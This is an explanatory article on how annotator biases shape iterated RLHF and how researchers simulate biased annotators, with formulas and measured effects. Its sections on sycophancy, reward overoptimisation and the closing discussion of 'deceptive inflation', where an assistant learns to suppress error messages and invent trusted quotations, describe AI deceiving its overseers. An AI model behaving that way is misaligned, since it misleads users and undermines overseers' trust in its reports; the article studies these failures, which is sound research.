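# Modelling annotator bias in iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback

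## Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback and the annotator's place in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue whatever it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions or stray text from a web page. Developers therefore train it first on examples of questions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then use RLHF to move it towards the answers people prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method from experiments on Atari games in 2017 to the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, which made RLHF widely known. For mathematics and code, developers have since added a form of reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than a person, checks the result. They still use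 human preferences to guide training where no such check exists.

Annotators, most of them paid workers, supply the judgements. They get tired, guess, and share common misconceptions. In iterated RLHF, developers collect labels on the current model's answers, retrain the model, and repeat the process with the retrained model. An error that annotators make consistently can enter the training at every round. To study what happens to such an error, researchers usually replace the annotators with a program whose errors they control.

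### One round of training

Given the prompt "When was the Eiffel Tower finished?", the policy, as the language model under training is usually called, produces two answers. They can differ because the policy picks each word at random according to its own probabilities. Answer A might be "In 1889", and answer B might be "Gustave Eiffel's company completed the tower in the spring of 1887, well ahead of the World's Fair." Answer B is false because building only began in 1887.

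An annotator reads two answers to a prompt and picks one. The resulting preference label records only the prompt, the answers and the choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a comparison can hide how strongly the annotator felt. It also hides the reason for the choice, so an annotator who picks an answer because its date is correct and one who picks it because it is short produce identical labels.

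The developers then fit a reward model to a large set of these labels. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score r, for any answer to any prompt. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point for A gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), summed over all the pairs. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The formula also does not represent why annotators disagree. If 73 per cent of them choose A, that pair pulls the two scores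 towards a gap of one point, whether the other 27 per cent had different tastes, were careless or did not know when the tower opened.

In the last step the policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process can end in strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model, generally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the quantity to maximise in its standard form:

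reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π(y | x) and π_ref(y | x) are the probabilities of that answer under the policy and the reference model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the deduction is 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives the KL penalty its name. The coefficient β controls how closely the policy can follow the reward model, faults included.

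Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. For the policy that maximises the reward above, r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, so developers can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with the β · log terms and fit the language model to the labels directly. Lambert describes this as a simpler way to solve the same problem. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), an analysis of the annotator's role, extends almost all of its argument to DPO because the preference data are the same.

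Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer goes to the user or into a set of examples for further fine-tuning. A label that favours the false date in answer B can cause harm in any of these ways.

### Why developers collect labels again

A reward model learns from answers that an early version of the policy wrote. Training then changes the policy, and by the end of the round the reward model is scoring answers unlike any in its training data. Its scores are least trustworthy there, and the policy is under pressure to find whatever it overrates. (If the score keeps rising while the quality falls, the result is overoptimisation.)

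Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, encountered this problem at Anthropic. Their reward models became less well calibrated at high scores. A calibrated reward model that puts the chance of a preference at 80 per cent is right about 80 per cent of the time. They attributed the failure to a shortage of training pairs with such high-scoring answers, so they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers converse with it, choosing the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, used those to train new policies, and repeated the process roughly once a week.

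RLHF narrows the range of answers a policy gives, so later comparisons risked being too similar to be very informative. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by deploying several versions of the policy at once, saved at different stages of training.

That was four years ago, and repetition has since become normal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the production pipeline as "rarely a single pass", and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and Meta's Llama series among the systems whose developers have used iterated training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines one version called "periodic RLHF". In each round, the newest policy writes the answers for a fresh batch of labels. The reward model is then reset to its starting parameters and fitted to all the labels so far,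 and the policy is reset to its own starting parameters and trained on the new reward model. Only the labelled answers pass from one round to the next, so under this scheme a bias can carry over between rounds only through that data.

Commercial pipelines are messier. *Command A* (2025) describes one from Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. For its instruction-following data, human annotators rate two answers to each prompt. If the ratings differ, the answers become a preference pair, and ties are dropped. If the better answer falls short of the top rating, the annotator rewrites it. These pairs train both the language model and the reward model. Cohere's developers also experimented with a loop in which the latest saved versions of the model write new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers retrain on preference pairs built from those scores.

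The loop resembles iterated RLHF, but the reward model judges the new answers instead of a person, which is the most important difference here. Annotators' errors enter through the human ratings, and the reward model then applies what it learned from those ratings to successive batches of answers that no annotator has compared. A reader of any "iterative" pipeline should check who or what supplies the labels after the first round.

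### Annotator error and reward-model error

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method's difficulties into those that arise in the human feedback, in the reward model and in the training of the policy. The first two kinds are easy to confuse because both result in a bad answer with a high score.

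Annotator error is the gap between what annotators prefer and what is actually better. If most annotators choose the 1887 answer because the extra detail makes it sound well informed, that is annotator error, and a reward model that scores the answer highly has correctly predicted their preference. Reward-model error is the gap between the reward model's scores and the annotators' preferences. Suppose annotators reliably pick correct answers, and the correct answers in the training set happen to contain bulleted lists more often than the wrong ones. The reward model may then give high scores to lists, including lists of nonsense that every annotator would reject.

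Developers can find the second kind of error by comparing scores with held-out human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, describes several rounds of testing a reward model against careful human labels, finding the kinds of pairs on which it does badly, and sending more such pairs for annotation. Checks like this cannot uncover annotator error, because the human labels used for the comparison contain the same error as the reward model.

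Collecting fresh labels on the new policy's answers in each round can reduce reward-model error, because the labels record what annotators think of those answers, but it does not reduce annotator error. If the same people keep choosing confident falsehoods, a reward model that imitates them more accurately each round will learn to favour confident falsehoods, and its calibration against their labels will look excellent.

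### Noise and bias

Annotators' mistakes also differ in whether more data will average them out. Casper and colleagues write the feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the person, x the example shown and ε a random disturbance. Random label noise belongs in ε, as when an annotator near the end of a shift means to click the left-hand answer but clicks the right-hand one, regardless of what either answer contains. Systematic bias belongs in f, as when an annotator with forty seconds for each pair always assumes the longer answer is more thorough.

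Random labelling errors and shared bias affect the reward model differently. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators would choose A over B, and one label in ten is flipped by accident. The recorded share for A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent. A still has the majority, so with enough labels the reward model will rank the answers correctly. The noise does shrink the score gap implied by the Bradley-Terry formula from 1.39 to 1.05, so the same KL penalty holds the policy back more. Now suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer a false answer because it is worded more confidently. The recorded share for that answer will be somewhere near 60 per cent with a hundred labels and very near it with ten thousand, so more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

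The usual quality controls reduce independent annotator errors but not shared ones. For its data on tool use, Cohere took a majority vote of at least three annotators. If each annotator errs independently one time in ten, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using three annotators per pair and removing pairs on which fewer than 70 per cent agree, which with three people leaves only the unanimous ones. But three annotators who share a misconception will also be unanimous, and their label will pass the filter. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across annotators. In their example, a task asks for text that satisfies certain constraints, and annotators may come to prefer evasive answers with little content.

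### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The 1887 answer is an example. Another is a detail in a summary that is not in the original document, even if the detail turns out to be true, because the model had no grounds for it. Guesses that the model marks as guesses and fiction that the user asked for are not hallucinations.

Annotator error is easiest to define for hallucination, since there is usually a fact of the matter, unlike with tone or style, where there often isn't. Good instructions also help least with hallucination. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and that they should choose helpful and honest replies, but did not expect RLHF to be the best route to honesty. Annotators can apply such an instruction only to falsehoods they recognise. The reward model learns from their approval, which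 they give to unnoticed falsehoods as readily as to true statements.

### Why researchers simulate annotators

The obvious experiment would recruit annotators with a known bias and run several rounds, but the first obstacle is cost. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey, calls the repeated procedure "expensive and time-consuming". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per human comparison, with a language model's judgement about ten times cheaper. A modest study might test five strengths of one bias over four rounds and repeat each run three times to allow for chance. Because each policy writes its own answers, this would require sixty separate collections of labels. At 1,000 comparisons each, the human labels alone would cost between $120,000 and $300,000.

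A larger budget would not remove the other obstacles. Researchers cannot set a person's fondness for confident answers to a chosen level without changing anything else about that person. Annotators arrive with their own biases, in unknown amounts, and by the third round they have had practice that they lacked in the first. Researchers also often don't know which answer was better, so they cannot say whether annotators were wrong. Determining this for a long medical explanation may take a specialist an hour.

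A simulated annotator is a program, reward model or language model that supplies the preference labels in place of a person. The rest of the round can stay the same. The researcher builds in the bias, sets its strength, and decides in advance what counts as the truth, either by using questions with known answers or by treating a larger "gold" reward model as the standard.

Asghari and colleagues simulated all their human choices with a reward model that was trained on real human feedback and was much larger than the policies they were training. They argue that this simulator behaves in more complex ways than the policies can, as people may also do, so their results are more likely to carry over to human choices. The argument is reasonable for their purpose, which was to learn from fewer labels. The simulator is less useful for studying bias, because it inherits whatever biases its annotators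 had, in proportions that nobody set. To study a particular bias, a researcher has to add it deliberately.

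## Choosing which annotator errors to simulate

A useful simulation copies an error that people make, at a strength somebody has measured. A researcher could program a simulated annotator with any rule, such as preferring answers with an even number of words, and the model might well learn that preference, but the result would reveal little about RLHF as developers practise it. Besides an error's strength, the researcher needs to know which answers trigger it and whether annotators tend to share it, because errors that differ from person to person partly cancel out.

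Researchers have measured several such errors. Most of the effects are modest, and some of the measurements used models from 2022 and 2023, whose answers differ from those annotators see today.

### Assertive wording

The experiment most relevant to hallucination is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024). The researchers asked five models, all from 2023 or earlier, for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some requests included an instruction to answer authoritatively, and others an instruction to answer cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific then marked the errors in each answer without seeing the instruction. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table excludes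 refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |

Answers given under the assertive instruction contained more errors, and the crowdworkers detected fewer. Only the drop in detection reflects annotator behaviour. Dividing the gap between the researchers' and crowdworkers' error rates by the researchers' rate gives a rough miss rate, the share of false answers that annotators miss. It is 43 per cent for cautious answers, 79 per cent for ordinary ones and 91 per cent for assertive ones. These are low estimates because they assume that every error the crowdworkers marked was real.

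The figures above also describe a panel of annotators, not an individual. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues collected four verdicts on each answer and took the majority, so an error that only one annotator noticed was not counted. If four annotators notice errors independently, individual miss rates of about 45, 70 and 82 per cent would produce the panel figures. A simulation in which one annotator labels each pair should start from the individual rates.

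The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, which worked out to a median of over £13 an hour and suggests a typical pair took less than three minutes. Annotators with more time might do better.

The true error rates come from small samples, with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With only six errors, the miss rate for cautious answers could plausibly be anything from near zero to about 70 per cent. The miss rate for assertive answers is more reliable, because even if the true error rate were only 15 per cent, the crowdworkers would still have missed about 85 per cent of the errors. The researchers who supplied the "expert" verdicts also designed the experiment, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

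An annotator may also notice an error without rejecting the answer. In the earlier experiment on 900 answers, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. A regression of the ratings on the errors associated a factual error with a loss of 0.35 points and a refusal to answer with a loss of 0.95. An annotator who spots a false date may therefore still prefer that answer to one that declines to help. A simulation needs separate numbers for how often the annotator notices a falsehood and how much a noticed falsehood counts against the answer.

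### Hedged answers

Annotators can also penalise expressions of doubt in correct answers. "In 1889, I think" and "In 1889" give the same correct date for the Eiffel Tower, but a label that favours the second trains the model to drop the qualification. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a human bias against uncertain language in the preference datasets used for RLHF, and argues that models trained on such data, whether with reinforcement learning or DPO, become reluctant to express uncertainty.

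Hosking and colleagues similarly found that answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest overall ratings. But that instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and people dislike refusals, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of hedging.

More recently, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reported that reward models' accuracy in choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when an expression of uncertainty was put in front of that answer. This large effect may combine annotators' dislike of hedging with whatever the reward models added in learning it. Giving a simulated annotator a penalty of this size would risk counting the reward models' contribution twice, because the simulation trains its own reward model. It would be safer to try several strengths of annotator penalty and see which produces a reward model with a similar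 fall in accuracy.

### Length and lists

Crowdworkers in the Hosking experiments gave longer answers higher ratings until repetition became a problem, after which the ratings fell. The answers ran to about 300 words. The experiments did not vary length while holding content fixed, so some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher ratings. For example, a shorter how-to guide may be worse because it omits a step.

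To simulate length bias as an error, a researcher needs pairs in which the extra words add nothing, such as an answer and a padded copy of it. The simulated annotator should also stop favouring longer answers at the length where real annotators do. If it always favours the longer answer, each round of training can push the policy towards answers so long that real annotators would mark them down. The simulation would then attribute to people a failure that their own labels would have limited.

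The evidence for lists is weaker. AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback, compared human and simulated annotators' preferences for longer responses and for lists. However, preferring a list can be reasonable when the content is a series of steps. A researcher who treats this preference as an error should say that its strength is an assumption and vary that strength across simulations.

### Agreement with the user

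A model that tells users what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy, is sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause in the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had published in 2022. They drew 15,000 pairs at random and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

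P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1, 0 or −1 for each feature, depending on which answer has more of it, and α is the strength of that feature. The function σ turns a score gap into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of the human choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

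No single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50 to 56 per cent, which is a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness. GPT-4 labelled the features, so its labelling errors limit how well the regression can separate agreement from the other 22. The regression also does not distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one.

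Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model matched the majority human label for 92 per cent of the 299 answers in a test set. They applied it to the same Bai data and to two other collections: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between different models' answers, and Community Alignment, which gathers comparisons from annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

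| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, annotators chose the more agreeable answer in about 59 per cent of pairs in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. The figure for the Bai data is close to the 56 per cent from the regression, although it does not adjust for other differences between the answers.

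Much of this preference was harmless. When the user's factual claim was valid, annotators in the Bai data rightly preferred the more agreeable answer, by a margin of 14.5 points. The datasets differed when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in the Bai data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the answer that disagreed with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task may explain part of the difference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may simply pick a favourite, while the Community Alignment study encourages people to think about values.

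A simulated annotator that adds the same bonus for agreeing with the user on every prompt will misrepresent the people it imitates. The size of the bonus should depend on whether the user is right, and the researcher should say which group of annotators the simulation is meant to model. When the user's claim is false, a bonus of zero and a large positive bonus are both realistic.

### Beliefs about the model

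Annotators may judge an answer partly by what they think the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who trusts the car to steer well may prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference is dangerous if the car steers badly.

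They tested the idea with videos from a driving simulator. One group of participants first watched a car drive safely, another watched it drift and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more careful one. After attention checks and the random removal of a few people to make the groups equal, 138 of the 259 recruits remained, with 46 in each group. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

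People who had seen the crash preferred careful driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, which measures how far one group's responses tend to exceed another's, was 0.31. This means that if one person is picked at random from each group and their preferences differ, there is about a two-in-three chance that the person who saw the crash prefers careful driving more. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the result depends on comparing two opposite kinds of preparation. Judging driving clips is also very different from judging text, because a reader of a historical answer doesn't have to predict what the model will do next.

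The researchers also built a simulated labeller that could be wrong about how often an agent made random moves. The agent crossed a grid with dangerous cliffs and moved at random at a fixed rate. When the agent never moved at random, labels based on the correct belief led to an average return of 7.92, while labels that assumed 30 per cent random moves led to 1.71. But when the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time, labels that assumed no random moves did better than labels based on the true rate.

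This bias is relevant to iterated RLHF because it could change between rounds. Annotators who watched an early model fail may keep distrusting a better one, or may relax too soon after a good batch. We can't estimate the size of the bias in language tasks from the driving study, but the study gives a reason to simulate a bias that depends on the round.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Inconsistent labelling can lean in one direction, even when it looks like random noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many RLHF labels do not reflect genuine preferences, and they give examples of inconsistency. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two equivalent requests for help sabotaging a reactor at 100 and 0.

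To study the consequences, they used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. For each annotator, they calculated how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or child safety, and divided this by how much that person's ratings varied across randomly chosen prompts. A ratio near 1 means the theme made little difference to how much the ratings varied.

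Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave average ratings 13.19 points out of 100 higher than the less consistent half. The abstract presents this gap as the change in mean ratings after removal, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by roughly 6.6 points, because that average lies about midway between the two. In an appendix that simulates panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when the panels contained only the more consistent annotators, and 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones.

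The less consistent annotators were more permissive, and neither demographic nor psychological traits usefully predicted who they would be. One weakness of the measure is that prompts within a theme differ in severity, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from grave ones will also show more variation. The data are harm ratings of single prompts, so the 18.6 per cent is not an error rate for choices between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

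Researchers who simulate careless annotators by flipping labels at random can assume without noticing that careless errors don't lean in any one direction. In this dataset they did, so researchers should check that assumption when designing a simulation.

### Errors that annotators share

Suppose fifty annotators each label the same number of pairs in which one answer is confidently false. Without any bias they would split evenly, because few of them can tell which answer is right. If one annotator always picks the confident answer, that answer's share of the labels rises from 50 to 51 per cent. If instead all fifty pick it 60 per cent of the time, its share rises to 60 per cent. The shared bias shifts the labels ten times as far, although no annotator looks unusual compared with the others.

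Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write this as

recorded share = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the share without the bias, f is the fraction of labels that the bias affects and δ is its average effect on those labels. The number of annotators does not appear in the formula, but it does matter when individual leans point in random directions. If each of the fifty has a personal lean of about ten points, some for the confident answer and some against, the average lean will typically be only about 1.4 points.

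Annotators' judgments can also be correlated without a lasting bias, for instance because one contractor trained them all in the same week. This correlation doesn't change the average shift fδ, but it reduces the effective sample size. With clusters of n annotators and a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 20.9, so the sample is equivalent to about 48 independent annotators. On an evenly balanced pair, the standard error of the recorded share grows from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

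Simulations of iterated training should distinguish lasting annotator biases from deviations shared within a single batch of labels. A lasting bias pushes the model in the same direction every round. A deviation shared within one batch acts as a bias for that round, but the next batch may push the model in a different direction. Researchers should state whether their simulated bias stays fixed or changes with each new set of labels.

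### Stress as a possible common cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could shift many annotators at once. Under sustained strain, they suggest, people may come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user without conditions and delay practical advice. This is an untested hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers read violent and abusive material, and no study has shown that strain changes preference labels in RLHF. They set out five predictions:

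- Annotators' preference for unconditional validation increases as they see more distressing content over time.
- Trained models show the style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and little on neutral ones.
- On prompts about distress, affected models offer more validation for each suggestion of help than models trained under ordinary conditions.
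- When a prompt falls between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models are more likely to engage than to issue a stock refusal.

Only the predicted increase with exposure concerns the annotators themselves, and testing it requires individual labelling records that companies do not publish. The other predictions concern finished models, where a warm style could equally come from a deliberate product decision or other training data. It would weaken the hypothesis if label patterns stayed stable after allowing for changes of topic, model and instructions, or if they did not drift within working sessions. Until somebody runs such tests, researchers can simulate stressed annotators to explore what would happen if the hypothesis were true, choosing f and δ freely.

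### The candidates compared

For a study of hallucination, the natural starting point is to simulate annotators missing errors in assertive answers. The measured effect is large, it persisted when several annotators' verdicts were pooled, and it directly concerns false claims. The miss rates come from 2023 models and a few dozen errors, so a researcher should test a range of values around them.

| Bias | Measured size | Do annotators share it? | When it appears |
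|---|---|---|---|
| Missing errors in assertive answers | Crowdworkers' error rate 22.3 points too low for assertive answers, 5.4 for cautious ones (Hosking and colleagues) | Yes, it survives pooled verdicts | Answers with factual errors |
| Penalising uncertainty | Reward-model accuracy down 22.6% on average (*One Bias After Another*); same direction in human data (*Relying on the Unreliable*) | Probably, since it appears in pooled preference data | Hedged answers, including correct ones |
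| Favouring length and lists | Ratings rise with length, then fall (Hosking and colleagues); strength for lists is an assumption | Length: visible in average ratings | Longer answers, until they repeat themselves |
| Favouring agreement | Up to about 6 points (Sharma and colleagues); margins of 1.5 to 10.6 points (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Within some groups; near zero in others | Prompts in which the user makes a claim |
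| Judging by beliefs about the model | Cliff's delta of 0.31 between opposite primings (Dandekar and colleagues) | Among people with similar experience of the model | Driving clips; untested on text |
| Inconsistent, permissive harm ratings | 13.19-point gap between halves; 18.6% of majority verdicts change (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Partly: inconsistent annotators lean the same way | Ratings of harmful prompts |
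| Preferring validation under stress | None yet (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk) | Yes, according to the hypothesis | Predicted for prompts about distress |

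## Writing a bias as a rule for choosing between two answers

A simulated annotator needs a rule that turns two answers into a probability of choosing one of them. Most published rules add terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. Two answers to the question "When was the Eiffel Tower finished?" will illustrate what each term does. Answer A, "In 1889, I think", is true but hedged, while answer B, "In the spring of 1887", is false but confident.

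### Consistency, random flips and a bonus

The researcher gives each answer a true quality q, on the same scale as Bradley-Terry scores. An annotator with sound but imperfect judgement chooses A with probability

P(A preferred) = σ(k(q_A − q_B))

where σ is the logistic function and k is the annotator's consistency. At k = 0 the annotator tosses a coin, and as k grows the better answer wins almost every time. Researchers call such an annotator noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational. If A is better by 1 and k is 1, A wins 73 per cent of comparisons.

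*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) varied this consistency to test a labelling interface that breaks long answers into separate claims. In the simulation, the interface helped mainly when annotators were uncertain. A study with 160 people found the same pattern: accuracy rose 4.7 per cent overall and 6.4 per cent among uncertain participants. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the existing labels in Bai and colleagues' data, which contain errors.

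To add accidental mistakes, the researcher flips each choice with probability e:

P(A preferred) = (1 − e) · σ(k(q_A − q_B)) + e · σ(k(q_B − q_A))

With a flip rate e of 20 per cent, A wins 64 per cent of comparisons. Flips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, which here reduces it from 23 points to 14. A still wins most comparisons for any e below one half.

Reward models don't follow this formula exactly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly flipped up to half the labels in Bai and colleagues' data and measured the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. The gap halved when 16 per cent of labels were flipped for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and at 33 per cent for one with 2 billion. With a perfect fit to the flipped labels, the gap would have halved by 25 per cent at the latest. A reward model trained on pure noise also ranked answers by length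 instead of at random. Researchers should therefore run a version with random flips alone before they attribute a preference for length to the bias they simulated.

A systematic bias needs a bonus b for some feature f, which here is confidence:

P(A preferred) = σ(k(q_A − q_B) + b(f_A − f_B))

Suppose B is more confident by 1 and b is 1.5. The total inside the brackets is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so A wins only 38 per cent of comparisons. B wins most comparisons once the bonus for the feature exceeds the difference in quality, which here happens when b passes 1. Sharma and colleagues' regression has the same form, and its largest effects correspond to a b of about 0.24. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also extends Bradley-Terry to evaluators who favour items from one group.

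Swapping the wording, so that the true answer is the confident one, gives the right-hand column below.

| Rule, with k = 1 | Hedged truth beats confident falsehood | Confident truth beats hedged falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 73% | 73% |
| 20% flips | 64% | 64% |
| Bonus of 1.5 for confidence | 38% | 92% |
| Bonus and 20% flips | 43% | 75% |

If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the annotator with the bonus picks the truth 65 per cent of the time and the annotator with flips picks it 64 per cent of the time. A researcher who checks only overall accuracy could not tell them apart, even though one of them teaches the model to prefer confident falsehoods.

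The researcher must also decide whether the consistency k multiplies the bonus. In the formula above it does not, so raising k from 1 to 3 raises the probability of choosing A from 38 to 82 per cent. This version suits a habit that careful reading can overcome. But if annotators believe that confident answers are better, the bonus belongs inside the brackets with quality, as σ(k(q_A − q_B + b(f_A − f_B))). Raising k to 3 then lowers the probability of choosing A to 18 per cent, because the annotator applies a mistaken standard more consistently. The two versions agree at k = 1, so readers can't tell which one the author intended if a study keeps k at 1.

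### Falsehoods that the annotator misses

The bonus describes an annotator who weighs the falsehood in B but lets confidence outweigh it. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly failed to notice such errors at all, which calls for a miss rate m. Suppose A is better by 1 only because B is false. An annotator who misses the falsehood sees two equally good answers:

P(A preferred) = (1 − m) · σ(k(q_A − q_B)) + m · 0.5

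A wins 54 per cent of comparisons when the individual miss rate is 82 per cent, the rough estimate for assertive answers. Even if the annotator missed every falsehood, A would lose only the advantage of being true and would still win half. B can win a majority only if some other feature favours it. Adding the 1.5 bonus for confidence to both parts of the formula lowers A's share to 22 per cent.

When both answers are false, an annotator can come to prefer one kind of answer because they miss its errors more often. Suppose the annotator misses 45 per cent of hedged falsehoods and 82 per cent of assertive ones, and each falsehood they notice lowers an answer's score by one point. They catch only the hedged error in 45 per cent of comparisons and only the assertive error in 8 per cent. The assertive answer therefore wins 59 per cent of the time, although no term in the rule rewards confidence.

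### Annotators who see only part of the work

A fixed miss rate does not explain why the annotator misses anything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, derive the mistake from what the annotator can see. Their annotator forms a belief about what the model did and compares the qualities to be expected under that belief:

P(A preferred) = σ(k(expected q_A − expected q_B))

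Suppose one answer supports its claim with a quotation from a book that the annotator cannot open. The answer is worth 2 if the quotation is genuine and −3 if it is invented. An annotator who thinks the quotation is 80 per cent likely to be genuine values the answer at 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. A rival answer that admits to having no source is worth 0. With k = 1, the annotator picks the answer with the quotation 73 per cent of the time, even when the quotation is invented. An annotator who knew it was invented would pick that answer only 5 per cent of the time. If the annotator thinks the quotation is less than 60 per cent likely to be genuine, they pick the rival answer more than half the time.

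Lang and colleagues prove that when developers fit an ordinary reward model to unlimited comparisons of this kind, training favours the policy that looks best to the annotator. This holds provided that the same behaviour always gives the annotator the same view. If the favoured policy differs from the truly best one, it must have at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the policy looks better partly because annotators overestimate it more. In "overjustification", annotators underestimate the policy less, but its actual quality suffers as a result. The result also applies to DPO.

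They illustrate both faults with an assistant that installs software while the annotator reads a log. If the assistant can suppress error messages and the annotator rarely suspects this, training favours suppression. In the other case, a successful installation leaves no message, and the annotator too readily suspects that the assistant skipped the installation, so the assistant learns to print long logs that the annotator would rather not read.

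An annotator who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly would not misjudge it on average, though that is hard to achieve in iterated training. If 80 per cent of quotations are genuine in the first round, the annotator's 80 per cent trust in them is justified. But the labels reward invented quotations as much as genuine ones, so the share of genuine quotations can fall in later rounds while the annotator's trust stays at 80 per cent.

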